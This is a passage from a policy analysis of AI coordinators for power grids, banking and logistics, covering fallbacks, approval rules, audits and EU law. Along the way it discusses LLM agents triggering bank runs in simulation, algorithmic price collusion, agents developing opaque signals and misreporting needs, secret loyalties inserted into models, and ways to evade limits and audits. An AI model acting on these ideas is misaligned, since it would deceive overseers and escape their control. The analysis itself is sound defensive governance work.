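| Other industry refuses more than 100 MW | 67, 133, 100 | €63,300 | 23% |
| Other industry refuses any cut | 100, 200, 0 | €120,000 | 133% |

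Even a complete refusal by the data centres costs less than the equal cuts, which lose €70,000. A refusal by other industry costs much more, because other industry can give up power more cheaply than anyone else. The cost of a veto depends on who holds it and how easily others can make the cuts instead.

A veto can also save money when the planner is wrong. In the glassworks case, if other industry had refused to cut more than 100 MW, the true loss would have been about €93,300 instead of €139,600. Other industry would not have had to give the planner a reason for refusing.

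Too many vetoes can make the problem unsolvable. If the three groups refuse to go above 30, 80 and 150 MW, the grid is still 40 MW short and may collapse. The groups would have to agree beforehand on a rule for covering any shortfall, such as automatic relays that disconnect a fixed share of each group. A group could then use its veto to shift part of the burden, up to a point, but not to let the system fail.

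### What remains in the centre

The operator still sets the target. If it announced a shortage of 400 MW when the real one was 300 MW, the groups would lose €91,400 between them, 78 per cent more than necessary. They couldn't detect the overstatement from the price, because a high price looks the same whether the shortage is real or invented. To detect it, they would need their own measurements of the grid.

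Whoever writes the price rule also has power. In Grammatikos and colleagues' method, each customer gets its own price formula, because a customer at the end of a weak line affects the voltage more than one near the substation. The operator can send the formula without revealing the sensitive network data behind it, but a customer whose price is unusually bad then can't easily tell whether the cause is its place on the network or unfair treatment by the operator.

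The choice of admissible data also matters, because the scheme ignores any loss that the rule leaves out, even if everyone responds honestly. *Distributed Model Predictive Consensus* points out that in some networks, neighbouring systems can update the prices among themselves without a central body, though they would still need to agree on the rule.

Participants can cheat by hiding how cheaply they could cut their power use. If other industry settles at the going price, as above, but offers only 145 MW, the price rises to €413. That group's own cost after payment falls from €4,900 to €2,400, while the total loss rises by 3 per cent. Meters cannot detect this because they measure only how much power a factory gave up, not how much more it could have given up.

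Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect AI agents to misreport their needs in similar ways. Their framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, covers AI agents that interact across organisations. It distinguishes three groups: agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that follow shared rules, and agents that interact in open environments with no common authority. A price scheme for banks, grids and ports would belong to the second group.

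In that setting, each organisation controls only its own agents, so the other safeguards have to come from the shared rules and computer system. Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that let an agent show, for example, that it has enough funds without revealing its balance. They also suggest records of past conduct, which work only if an agent can't return under a new name. These tools could expose some lies about facts, but they would help less with claims about how much harm a future power cut would do. Whoever runs the shared system might also be able to exclude a participant, which is a much greater power than setting a price.

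### Running without the coordinator

A sector needs a fallback for when the coordinator fails or its instructions look wrong. In the 300 MW example, the fallback could be the rule of equal cuts, which needs no messages, prices or forecasts. The Swiss program has a small fallback in which each customer's controller keeps following the previous plan if a new one isn't ready in time.

A microgrid is a local power network with its own generators or batteries. It can disconnect from the main grid and run as an island, but at least one machine inside must then set the voltage and frequency that the others follow. Ordinary rooftop solar systems can't do this and normally shut down when the main grid fails.

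A microgrid that separates from the national grid must immediately match its supply and demand. If a district uses 50 MW and can generate only 20 MW, it has to disconnect 30 MW of demand as it separates, so engineers must decide in advance what to keep running, such as the hospital, water pumps and telephone exchange. *Dynamic Control and Optimization of Distributed Energy Resources in a Microgrid* (2014) uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) to manage such a network through an internal price that rises when demand exceeds supply. A microgrid could therefore keep coordinating its own equipment after losing contact with the national grid.

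The other sectors need different arrangements. A bank could keep a simple program that processes wages and small payments within fixed limits, and a hospital could hold enough medicine to last until someone arranges deliveries by telephone.

All of this means paying for equipment that stands idle most of the time, and idle equipment breaks without anyone noticing. Suppose the fallback has a 1 per cent chance of developing a hidden fault each month. If staff test it once a year and repair any faults, there is about a 6 per cent chance that it will be broken when they need it. If they test it every five years, the chance is about 25 per cent. A useful test would involve actually switching off the coordinator and having operators do its work, and some customers would probably notice.

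Local backup power has other weaknesses. Diesel runs out after a few days, and a district that has been supplying its neighbours makes their shortage worse when it separates from the main grid. The most important detail may be who can order the separation. If only the coordinator can, the backup protects the district from breakdowns but not from harmful decisions by the coordinator.

### Several approvals for irreversible actions

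Some actions are so hard to undo that no single person or program should be able to start them. Shu and Wei would give AI no authority over irreversible decisions. A less strict rule would let an AI propose such an action but require approval from several independent parties. Each party would hold its own cryptographic key, and the equipment would reject any command without enough valid signatures.

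Reid and colleagues compare this to the way companies stop one employee from both requesting and approving a large payment. They recommend requiring explicit approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment, and allowing a cancellation period afterwards where possible. Once an action has reached another organisation, the first organisation usually can't reverse it alone.

Requiring more signatures stops more harmful actions but also blocks more necessary ones. The results below are for approvers who err independently, each accepting 10 per cent of harmful actions and failing, through error or absence, to approve 10 per cent of necessary ones.

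| Approvals needed | Harmful actions that go ahead | Necessary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring approval from two out of three people leads to fewer harmful approvals and fewer blocked necessary actions than relying on one person. Requiring all three almost eliminates harmful approvals but blocks more than a quarter of necessary actions, which could be disastrous in an emergency.

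The figures depend heavily on the approvers being independent. If a false reading misleads all three in 5 per cent of harmful cases, the two-out-of-three rule lets through 7.7 per cent of them instead of 2.8. Approvers who rely on the same AI summary are hardly independent, even if they work for different organisations. A signature also can't show that the signer understood the plan, so this safeguard can become a formality as easily as a single approval can.

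Joint approval is also slow. Three officials could reasonably discuss whether to close a port for a week, but they couldn't have voted on each power cut during the nine minutes in Texas. For very fast actions, the parties would have to approve the conditions for acting in advance.

### Limits on size and speed

Hard limits restrict how much an automatic system can do before a person has time to react. They should be built into the equipment or a separate program so that the AI can't change them. For example, a grid controller might reject any instruction that cuts more than 20 MW in a minute. Reid and colleagues list similar tools for AI agents, including quotas, rate limits, compulsory delays before transactions take effect, and circuit breakers that slow or stop activity when it passes a threshold.

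The possible damage is roughly the permitted speed multiplied by the time people need to stop the system. If they need ten minutes, an AI limited to 5 MW a minute can wrongly cut no more than 50 MW. But the same AI would need an hour to make a necessary 300 MW cut. To finish within nine minutes, it would have to cut at least 33 MW a minute, and a fault at that speed could cut over 330 MW before anyone stopped it.

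No single limit on how quickly an AI can change power is enough, because an AI that can act fast enough to end an emergency can also cause one of about the same size. One solution is to raise the limit only when an independent instrument confirms the danger. The controller might normally allow changes of 5 MW a minute, but allow faster ones when a separate frequency meter shows that the grid is close to failure. This works only if the instrument measures the right thing. In April 2025, Spain's automatic power cuts started as designed, but they couldn't correct the excessive voltage.

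Many small actions can also add up to a large one. If 100 agents are each allowed to cut 5 MW, together they can remove 500 MW without breaking any individual limit. An AI could also delay a factory's payments, reduce its power and postpone its fuel delivery, and each step might look minor within its own sector. The limits would have to cover the combined effect on each customer, but checking that requires someone to see data from all three sectors.

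Reid and colleagues advise keeping some triggers secret so that agents can't stay just below them. Secrecy would also make it harder for customers who lost service to check whether the operator had applied the triggers fairly. An outside auditor could perhaps see the triggers without publishing them.

### Different models in different sectors

Using different AI models protects the sectors against a shared flaw, but less so if the models have similar training data or run in the same cloud. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can't normally see which model another one uses, so several may choose the same supplier by accident. Shared rules could require organisations to disclose which model they use.

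Using different models costs more, because each needs its own tests, contract and trained staff. It can also cause misunderstandings. For example, two systems might both have a field called "authorised" that means "approved for payment" in one and "approved for delivery" in the other. Each would process a message correctly by its own definition, and the mistake might appear only when the goods failed to arrive. Testing the systems together before use would catch some of these errors.

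A more basic objection to all decentralised schemes is that separate AI systems can cause a crisis even if each is working well and none has a hidden flaw.

### Bank runs among AI agents

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested this possibility with simulations they call FRAIL. They used seven recent language models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families. They did not instruct any agent to cause trouble.

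In the bank-run game, 15 agents each have one unit of money in a bank and decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw it. The bank holds little cash. Its other assets pay 1.131 per unit if it keeps them to the end, but only 0.85 if it sells them early. If nobody withdraws early, each agent receives 1.114. If everyone withdraws at the start, they share about 13.9 units, or 0.93 each. If each early withdrawal returns one unit, the bank can survive eight withdrawals but not nine. It therefore makes sense for an agent to withdraw if it expects most others to.

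The debt game has eight lenders and one borrower, whose loans come due before most of its assets pay out. Each lender can demand repayment or wait. In the crowdfunding game, a project needs 14 pledges from 15 investors within nine rounds. Investors earn interest on their money only until they pledge it. They get their pledges back if the project fails, so caution does less damage than in the other two games.

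When the agents could not communicate or make promises, they brought down the bank in 77 per cent of runs and the borrower in 83 per cent, and the crowdfunding project failed in 23 per cent. Fu and colleagues then tried three ways for agents to make commitments that the simulation enforced. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder paid agents to commit. In the second, the same party asked them to sign an unpaid agreement, which they could leave after giving notice. In the third, the depositors, lenders or investors formed a coalition among themselves.

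| Share of runs that succeeded | Bank run | Debt | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid agreements | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Coalitions worked best in bank runs, and unpaid agreements worked best in the debt game. In crowdfunding, paid commitments launched the most projects, but coalitions produced the highest total payoff across all players. Payment helped less than one might expect, partly because each promised payment added to what the bank or borrower owed, so the bank or borrower made few offers and fewer agents committed early.

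Early commitment seems to have mattered most. Runs succeeded 82 per cent of the time when agents committed more than 45 per cent of the money within the first three rounds, but only 37 per cent of the time when they committed 10 per cent or less. The commitments may not have caused all of the difference, because agents already inclined to stay were probably also more willing to commit. But agents that hadn't committed also withdrew less often when others had committed, which suggests that the commitments reassured them.

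The models behaved very differently. DeepSeek's agents saved the bank in all five baseline runs but lost the borrower in all five. Claude's agents lost the bank in every baseline run but saved it in all five runs with a coalition, while one of the two GPT models still lost it in all five. A regulator who tested a model in one game could badly misjudge how it would behave in another.

These results are good evidence that capable agents can create a panic together, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a real economy. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which both success and failure were possible, and ran each combination of model, game and rule only five times. All the agents in a run used the same model, so the experiments can't show whether a mixture of models would be safer. The commitments also gave agents fresher information, which may account for part of the improvement.

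The experiments also did not compare separate agents with a central controller. They do suggest that agents need some shared institution, but that it can be quite limited. In the most successful bank-run arrangement, depositors chose to join a coalition, and the simulation then enforced their promise to stay until they had given notice. Nobody could order a depositor to stay. A real system would need an enforcer that could lock a participant's money for an agreed period but could not decide who must commit.

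### Herding and collusion on a smart grid

Electricity markets could fail in similar ways. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical smart grid in which AI agents trade power on behalf of homes, suppliers and groups of small generators. An optimistic forecast leads a few trading agents to buy. The price rises, so agents that follow trends buy too, and news reports about the rise attract more buyers. The price then no longer reflects the cost of producing electricity, and a power station failure or a wave of selling can make it crash.

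Agents can also push up prices without agreeing to. One raises its price slightly, another follows, and the first learns that the increase was profitable. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36 per cent in places with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. If rival electricity suppliers all bought their pricing software from one company, that company could become a hidden centre in a market that looked competitive.

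Using different models protects against a shared flaw but does not guarantee that the systems will behave well together. Darius and colleagues also note that agents that sell when prices look too high can steady agents that follow trends, but adding agents that deliberately mislead both kinds could make the market swing unpredictably.

Another concern is that agents may develop their own signals for coordinating the grid. A method by Zhang and colleagues reportedly reduced communication between agents by 30 to 40 per cent while keeping the voltage at least as stable. But engineers may not understand such signals, and an attacker who learned them could send false ones. A fixed message format, such as a price and a number of megawatts, would be somewhat less efficient but leave less room for hidden meanings. Agents could still signal through the size or timing of their bids.

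The smart-grid analysis explores what could happen, but it isn't an experiment and can't show how likely any of these failures are. Some of the individual steps have better support. Reid and colleagues describe simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents shared fisheries and pastures. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint won't work when less careful competitors can take more, and they recommend enforced quotas or prices.

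They also propose monitoring all participants for matching price changes and sudden surges, with automatic pauses when these become dangerous. Such a monitor could catch problems that no single company would see. But if it covered every bid, payment and delivery, its operator would have the panopticon power that Farrell and Newman describe. It would be safer if the operator could pause trading only for a short, fixed time, as a stock exchange does, and could not set prices or choose which customers to serve.

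## Institutional safeguards: dividing authority

A controller that rejects power cuts faster than 20 MW a minute protects customers only if nobody can secretly raise that limit. Institutional safeguards determine who can change such limits, who can refuse an order and who sees the records afterwards. Most of the proposed safeguards come from work on AI companies, armies or banks.

### Two plans for dividing power

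*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sets out the broader plan, which counts four actors in society: people, the state, enterprises and AI. It includes AI because some systems already make decisions that everyone else has to work around, and it takes no position on whether AI is conscious or deserves rights. Each actor can hold economic power, physical power, recognised authority, control over information, and influence over how people interpret that information. An AI coordinator would have economic power through banks and supply chains, and physical power through the grid.

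The plan borrows from James Madison, who helped design the US constitution so that central and local authorities would check each other. At the centre, independent bodies could demand documents from anyone who runs a powerful AI. Operators would owe a legal duty to the people their AI affects, and AI would be barred from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. The state would have its own AI so that it did not depend entirely on companies. Away from the centre, communities could refuse an AI system, people could override it in high-stakes decisions, and its authority would expire unless someone renewed it. For critical infrastructure, the article recommends central coordination but leaves operational authority with local operators.

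Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that distributed systems handle large shocks poorly and that too much centralisation creates single points of failure. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested it. Some of the checks they list are odd. Voting and lawsuits can restrain an abusive government, but their examples of how AI checks the state include misinformation and AI's ability to move faster than regulators. Those are harms, so it makes more sense to ask how the other three actors can check AI.

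Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups is narrower and more practical. It recommends that AI developers train their systems to obey the law, to refuse to help with a coup, and to refuse to build secret loyalties into other systems. It also recommends that developers let several independent groups try to make the systems break these rules, and that they maintain security even against their own senior executives. For governments, it recommends writing these requirements into contracts and laws, building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and forbidding the use of government AI for partisan ends. It also recommends that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

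Forethought is unsure which rules would work best, and accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them. It puts more trust in safeguards that neither side can remove alone, such as contract terms that the technology itself enforces. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives this idea mixed support. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, so contract terms protect the public only if most capable suppliers insist on similar ones.

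### A veto for each sector

The energy regulator, the central bank and the transport authority could each keep a veto over the coordinator's instructions in their own sector. Whoever controlled the coordinator could then cut off a printing firm's power, payments and deliveries together only if none of the three objected.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would give communities a similar veto, which they compare to environmental impact statements that let communities reject state projects. Federal impact statements in the United States are weaker, because an agency must study and publish a project's effects but can then go ahead even if the neighbours object. Communities would need a law that explicitly gives them a veto over a coordinator.

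Even a legal veto may not give its holder control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to overcome obstacles. The parts of the system must also have compatible goals.

These conditions help test whether a regulator's veto would work. An energy regulator that learns about power cuts only from the coordinator's reports cannot sense independently. If it has no engineers on duty, it cannot decide in time, and if its refusal does not stop the equipment, it cannot intervene. A regulator that can examine ten orders a day lacks capacity when the coordinator issues 5,000. A government could evade the veto without changing the law by cutting the regulator's staff.

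A veto that works can still do harm by delaying action while a failure spreads. Suppose the number of customers at risk doubles every five minutes, and each of three authorities takes five minutes to reply. The number grows eightfold before the coordinator can act if it asks them one after another, but only doubles if it asks them all at once.

The rules also have to specify whether silence counts as refusal or consent. If it counts as refusal, one unanswered call can block a rescue, but if it counts as consent, someone who wants to abuse the coordinator can send an order at night, when nobody is likely to respond. A reasonable compromise might treat silence as consent to small, reversible actions and as refusal of anything larger.

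A veto could also cover only part of an order. In Texas, a gas authority with a partial veto could have exempted the processing plants from the power cuts while the rest went ahead. The grid operator would still have needed the same total cut, so other customers would have lost power instead.

### Powers that expire

Some emergencies will require wider powers than the sectors would normally accept. A legislature could grant the coordinator these powers for a fixed period, after which they would expire automatically. This would keep them from becoming permanent because nobody acted to end them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would add public reports on how the state uses emergency AI, and an independent board that could withdraw the authority early.

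An expiry date is a weak restraint on emergency powers if the person who holds them can also renew them. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has extended it. In Canada, both houses of parliament have to vote on a declaration, which lapses after 30 days unless the government extends it. The government declared an emergency over blockades in 2022 and withdrew the declaration after nine days, while the Senate was still debating it. The parliamentary vote may not explain the difference between the two cases, since a foreign policy dispute can last far longer than a blockade.

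Routine renewal can make a short grant of emergency powers last for years. If each grant runs for 90 days and the legislature renews it nine times out of ten, the powers last 900 days on average, or about two and a half years. If it renews half the time, they last an average of 180 days. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, but any later extension needs 60 per cent.

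A government could also evade the deadline by declaring a new emergency or moving the powers into ordinary law. Or it could let the sectors become so dependent on the coordinator that legislators would be afraid to let the powers expire. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. After a public outcry, it replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments, which schools had already submitted. Legislators could end a coordinator's powers that easily only if each sector had a fallback ready.

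### Audits that can compel disclosure

An independent auditor could demand records, question staff and publish its findings, but would not run any part of the system. It would mainly guard against abuses that look like ordinary operation, such as a secret loyalty or a power cut to a newspaper hidden in a long list of other cuts.

Forethought wants auditors to examine a model's internal workings and its training data. Ideally, they would also see the training code and the full history of changes to it, because inserting a secret loyalty may leave traces there. If a company refuses outsiders this much access, its own staff could carry out the deeper audit while outsiders did a more limited one. This arrangement would be much weaker, since the company's leaders might be the people who inserted the loyalty.

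Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. A grid operator could recalculate the code before installing an update and reject any version the auditors had not approved. A matching fingerprint shows that the model is the one the auditors examined, though they may have missed problems in it.

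Random checks of the coordinator's decisions would miss many targeted abuses. Suppose it disconnects 10,000 addresses during a shortage, ten of them for political reasons. If auditors examine 100 of the addresses at random, they have about a 10 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. If they examine 1,000, the chance rises to 65 per cent, but they would still have to recognise that the disconnection was political. A complaint from one of the ten would lead them to the right record. Auditors therefore need a duty to investigate complaints and the power to see how the system ranked the other addresses.

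*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of oversight for financial AI. Software beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds, and each firm would check its own models against its policies and the law. Regulators would run AI agents that look for collusion or instability in anonymised data from many firms, where they might find patterns that no single bank can see. Independent auditors would form the fourth layer. However, the layers could share a weakness if they all used the same supplier's model.

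Companies can evade an audit by keeping important discussions off the record or by redacting documents, citing security. Forethought recommends that auditors see enough of the original material to judge whether the redactions are justified, and that the law protect employees who report abuses. Auditors also need secure funding, because a company that pays for its own audit can switch to a more lenient firm the following year.

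### Several suppliers and shared access

Governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. Forethought recommends this for armies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems would not be enough for a coup, and so that rival systems could monitor each other. An AI coordinator could likewise use software from different companies for power, payments and deliveries. Government buyers could reject any bid that would leave one company in control of all three.

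The number of contracts can be misleading because companies with different names may still share a cloud provider or an AI model. A secret loyalty in a shared model would affect every sector that used it. Forethought likewise argues that having several weapons manufacturers offers little protection if they all use AI from one developer. Contracts would therefore have to require companies to disclose their own suppliers and report any change.

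Separately developed models could also be alike. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research by Huh and colleagues suggesting that language models may converge on similar internal representations despite differences in design and training. Nobody knows how far this would make them behave alike, because developers can train similar models to act differently. The possibility is a reason to test rival models on the same emergencies and count how often they make the same mistake.

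Sharing access to the best systems addresses the separate danger that a few people will have far better AI than anyone who might oppose them. Forethought suggests sharing some abilities more widely than others.

| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible; otherwise staff, auditors, several parties and other trusted groups |
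| Cyberattack and defence | People who secure critical systems first, under close monitoring; others later |
| AI research | Employees in several teams, auditors and government evaluators |
| Military research | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

Regulators and opposition parties with access to the coordinator's model could check its plans. They might use it to find out whether a neighbouring grid has power to spare before accepting that factories must close. But the model would be of little use to them without the data behind the plan. A company could also evade the rule by giving outsiders the same model but far less computing power, so they could explore fewer options.

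Sharing carries risks. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos will probably spread to rival companies and eventually to open models. A smaller group could then disrupt important systems at a critical moment. This is a good reason to let grid operators and banks repair their weaknesses first, as Forethought recommends, but a much weaker reason to keep a coordinator's forecasts from the regulators who oversee it.

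### Separating the coordinator from the businesses it ranks

A company that ran the coordinator and owned power stations would have a reason to favour its own plants. Structural separation would bar it from owning businesses in the sectors it coordinates. A competition authority could enforce this by blocking mergers or ordering a company to sell assets. For the same reason, European law already separates the running of high-voltage grids from the generation and sale of electricity.

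Companies have found ways around such rules before. A 1906 US law barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, so that a railway with coal mines could not undercut rival mines. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that railways could still carry coal from companies in which they only owned shares. A rule for coordinators would have to cover shareholdings, long-term contracts and exclusive data deals as well as outright ownership.

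Separation removes a motive for abuse but leaves the coordinator's position unchanged. SWIFT, for example, was able to disconnect Iranian banks even though it did not compete with them. A competition authority could weaken a coordinator's position by barring any company from coordinating more than one sector, or by requiring coordinators to let customers move their data to a rival. The one-sector limit is stricter and would lose some of the benefit of joint decisions, though a shared price or an exchange of plans could recover part of it.

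Competition cases can take years, and authorities usually have to prove harm to competition rather than harm to democracy. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point to a view from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency that competition law should also keep private companies from gaining near-governmental control over essential infrastructure. An authority that took this view could act before prices rose or a newspaper lost electricity.

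### What bank-capital rules suggest

Banking regulators already put stricter requirements on companies whose failure would hurt everyone else. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest banks on their size, complexity, links with other institutions, business across borders, and how hard they would be to replace. Each counts for a fifth of the score, and the committee measures each as the bank's share of a worldwide total.

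The score places a bank in one of five buckets, which require extra capital worth 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3.5 per cent of the bank's assets, adjusted for risk. Capital here means shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The committee intended the top bucket to stay empty and discourage banks from growing into it, and it was still empty in the list published in November 2025. If a bank does reach it, the rules add a higher bucket, so the top one is always empty.

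For a coordinator, the equivalent of capital would be fallback capacity, because extra money would not keep homes warm if the coordinator failed. The amount needed could depend on how many customers rely on the coordinator, how long they can manage without it, and how much it can do before anyone can refuse.

The score should also measure how far a coordinator's customers in different sectors overlap. Suppose one coordinator handles electricity for 30 per cent of the population, payments for 40 per cent and deliveries for 20 per cent, while another handles payments for 90 per cent and nothing else. Both average 30 per cent across the three sectors, but only the first can withhold all three services from the same customer. If its customers in each sector are an independent random selection, 2.4 per cent of the population depends on it for all three (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2). If they overlap as much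 as possible, the figure is 20 per cent.

A version of the buckets for coordinators might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Customers who depend on it for all three services | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | A yearly report to each sector's regulator |
| 1–5% | A yearly test with the coordinator switched off |
| 5–10% | Fallback for 30 days and a second supplier ready to take over |
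| Over 10% | Fallback for 90 days and no new customers; meant to stay empty |

The sector regulators could calculate the score jointly, so that none of them could exempt a favoured company. The owner might still evade the rule by splitting the coordinator into several companies, so regulators would have to count companies together if they shared an owner or a model. The coordinator could also drop customers just before the measurement and take them back afterwards. Banks have done something similar at the end of the year, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the whole year instead of year-end figures.

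Under the banking rules, the committee caps the points that a bank can receive for being hard to replace. This cap would transfer badly to a coordinator, because how hard it is to replace may be the most important measure.

### Deciding beforehand who leads

A fuel shortage that set off a bank run would involve ministers, regulators and companies that rarely work together. If they had to decide who was in charge during the crisis, the AI system's owner might take over only because it had a plan ready.

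*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies, their customers and foreign regulators. The paper cites a Chatham House study that found governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

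Their method uses a varied set of crisis scenarios instead of predicting which crisis will come. For each scenario, they ask what a government would have to be able to do, such as shutting down a system already in use, whether it could improvise this in time, and whether anything else would work instead. They listed 65 abilities and 28 scenarios, but had time to rate only 13 of the abilities, each at most twice.

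All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. In the most demanding scenario involving loss of control over AI, 12 of them had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one was missing. If a government had a 95 per cent chance of having each of the 12 ready, independently of the others, its chance of having all 12 ready would be only 54 per cent.

Getting institutions to work together helped in many scenarios but was decisive in only 4 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for containing an AI already in use. Assigning roles in advance would therefore be sensible and take little effort, but the lead institution would also need the means to stop an AI that is already running. Mengesha and colleagues put little weight on the exact figures, because the ratings are few and come from their own team.

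The pilot found governments least prepared for loss of control and concentration of power. Concentration of power is a problem for this approach because the institution named to lead might be the one abusing the coordinator. A government could also declare whichever type of crisis puts its own ministry in charge. It would be safer for one body to declare the crisis and another to lead the response, and for a court or the legislature to lead when the government itself is suspected of abuse.

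### When the overseer becomes the centre

An authority strong enough to stop a coordinator could use that power for its own ends. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this danger in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They discuss regulating AI through the specialised chips it needs, which governments can count and withhold more easily than software, but warn that this would also give governments more central control over an increasingly important resource. Companies might try to turn the regulator against their rivals, and a government might use the regulator to suppress dissent.

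A remote off switch is itself a danger, since anyone who takes it over can use it. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Anderson and Fuloria, *Who Controls the Off Switch?*, which raised this concern about smart electricity meters. A switch that let regulators disable a dangerous coordinator could also let an attacker disable it during a storm.

Sastry and colleagues propose keeping the regulator's job narrow. Only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip used in data centres, so a regulator could watch those chips and leave ordinary computers alone. The law should limit which controls the regulator can use and what information it can demand. Courts should be able to overturn its decisions, an internal inspector should investigate complaints, and someone should review the rules at least once a year. New technology might let a company prove it had followed a rule without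 revealing anything else. An overseer that received only these proofs would learn much less about people's lives than one that collected every payment and delivery record.

These safeguards assume that people will still see the overseer's orders as open to challenge. Forethought explores what could happen if they didn't, using the example of a committee that interprets AI systems' written rules in cases the rules don't settle. If powerful AI always followed the committee, its members could seize power by interpreting the rules in their own favour. Courts don't have this much power today, because soldiers and officials would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed to run the country. Forethought suggests that AI could instead predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but accepts that this is hard to define.

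Kurshan and colleagues prefer to have several regulators and independent auditors, so that an attacker who takes over a few of them does not control the whole system. This solves only part of the problem, because the risk also depends on what each overseer can do alone. Suppose there are five overseers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being taken over. If any one of them can switch the coordinator off, there is a 41 per cent chance that an attacker can do so. If three have to agree, the chance is 0.9 per cent. Each overseer could reasonably have the right to publish a warning alone, because a warning is less dangerous than a shutdown and easier to correct.

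An overseer should also have no power to give the coordinator new orders. If it could only pause the coordinator, and needed a court's approval to do so for more than a few days, it would find it hard to run the economy. The overseer could still threaten a pause, which would be a serious threat if homes and banks depended on the coordinator every hour, but would give it very little leverage if the three sectors could manage without the coordinator for three months.

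## What the law requires of AI in critical sectors

Suppose a private company sells one AI coordinator to a bank, a grid operator and a logistics firm. It scores the bank's loan applicants and holds back suspicious payments, chooses which districts the grid operator disconnects in a shortage, and decides which of the logistics firm's deliveries go first. The law in the EU, the UK and the US mostly deals with these uses one at a time, and some of them carry hardly any legal duties.

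### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One of its annexes lists the uses that qualify, which include scoring people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The list also covers AI meant to be a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Planning a private firm's deliveries isn't on the list, so under the Act a logistics firm using AI for this would mainly have to help its staff understand the AI they use.

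Whether the power cuts count depends on the definition of "safety component", which the EU changed in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The vendor decides the intended purpose. Software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

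A vendor probably couldn't exempt its coordinator from the law's requirements by describing it as a tool for running the grid at the lowest cost, because disconnecting the wrong district could cut power to people who depend on medical equipment at home.

The preamble to the original Act makes this less certain. It describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. Read literally, this covers a program that monitors the grid for danger but perhaps not one that the grid can't run without, which is more worrying. The preamble isn't binding, and the new definition suggests that both kinds are covered. The European Commission has also published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and the final version could settle the question.

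The vendor can also avoid the requirements by claiming that a listed system poses no significant risk because, for example, it only prepares material for a person's decision. The vendor must write down its reasons and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. If the grid's operators approve nearly every plan without reading it, the claim is wrong in substance, but an authority would only know that if it found out what happens in the control room.

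### Human oversight, from December 2027

Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the vendor will have to design the coordinator so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it safely. The grid operator will have to assign trained people with real authority to oversee it, and suspend its use if it appears dangerous.

The Act does not require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum time for a review. It also does not expressly require drills with the AI switched off. A company could install a stop button and have nobody left who could run the grid without the AI. Authorities and courts would have to decide whether that counts as the effective oversight the Act requires.

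These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, which include credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

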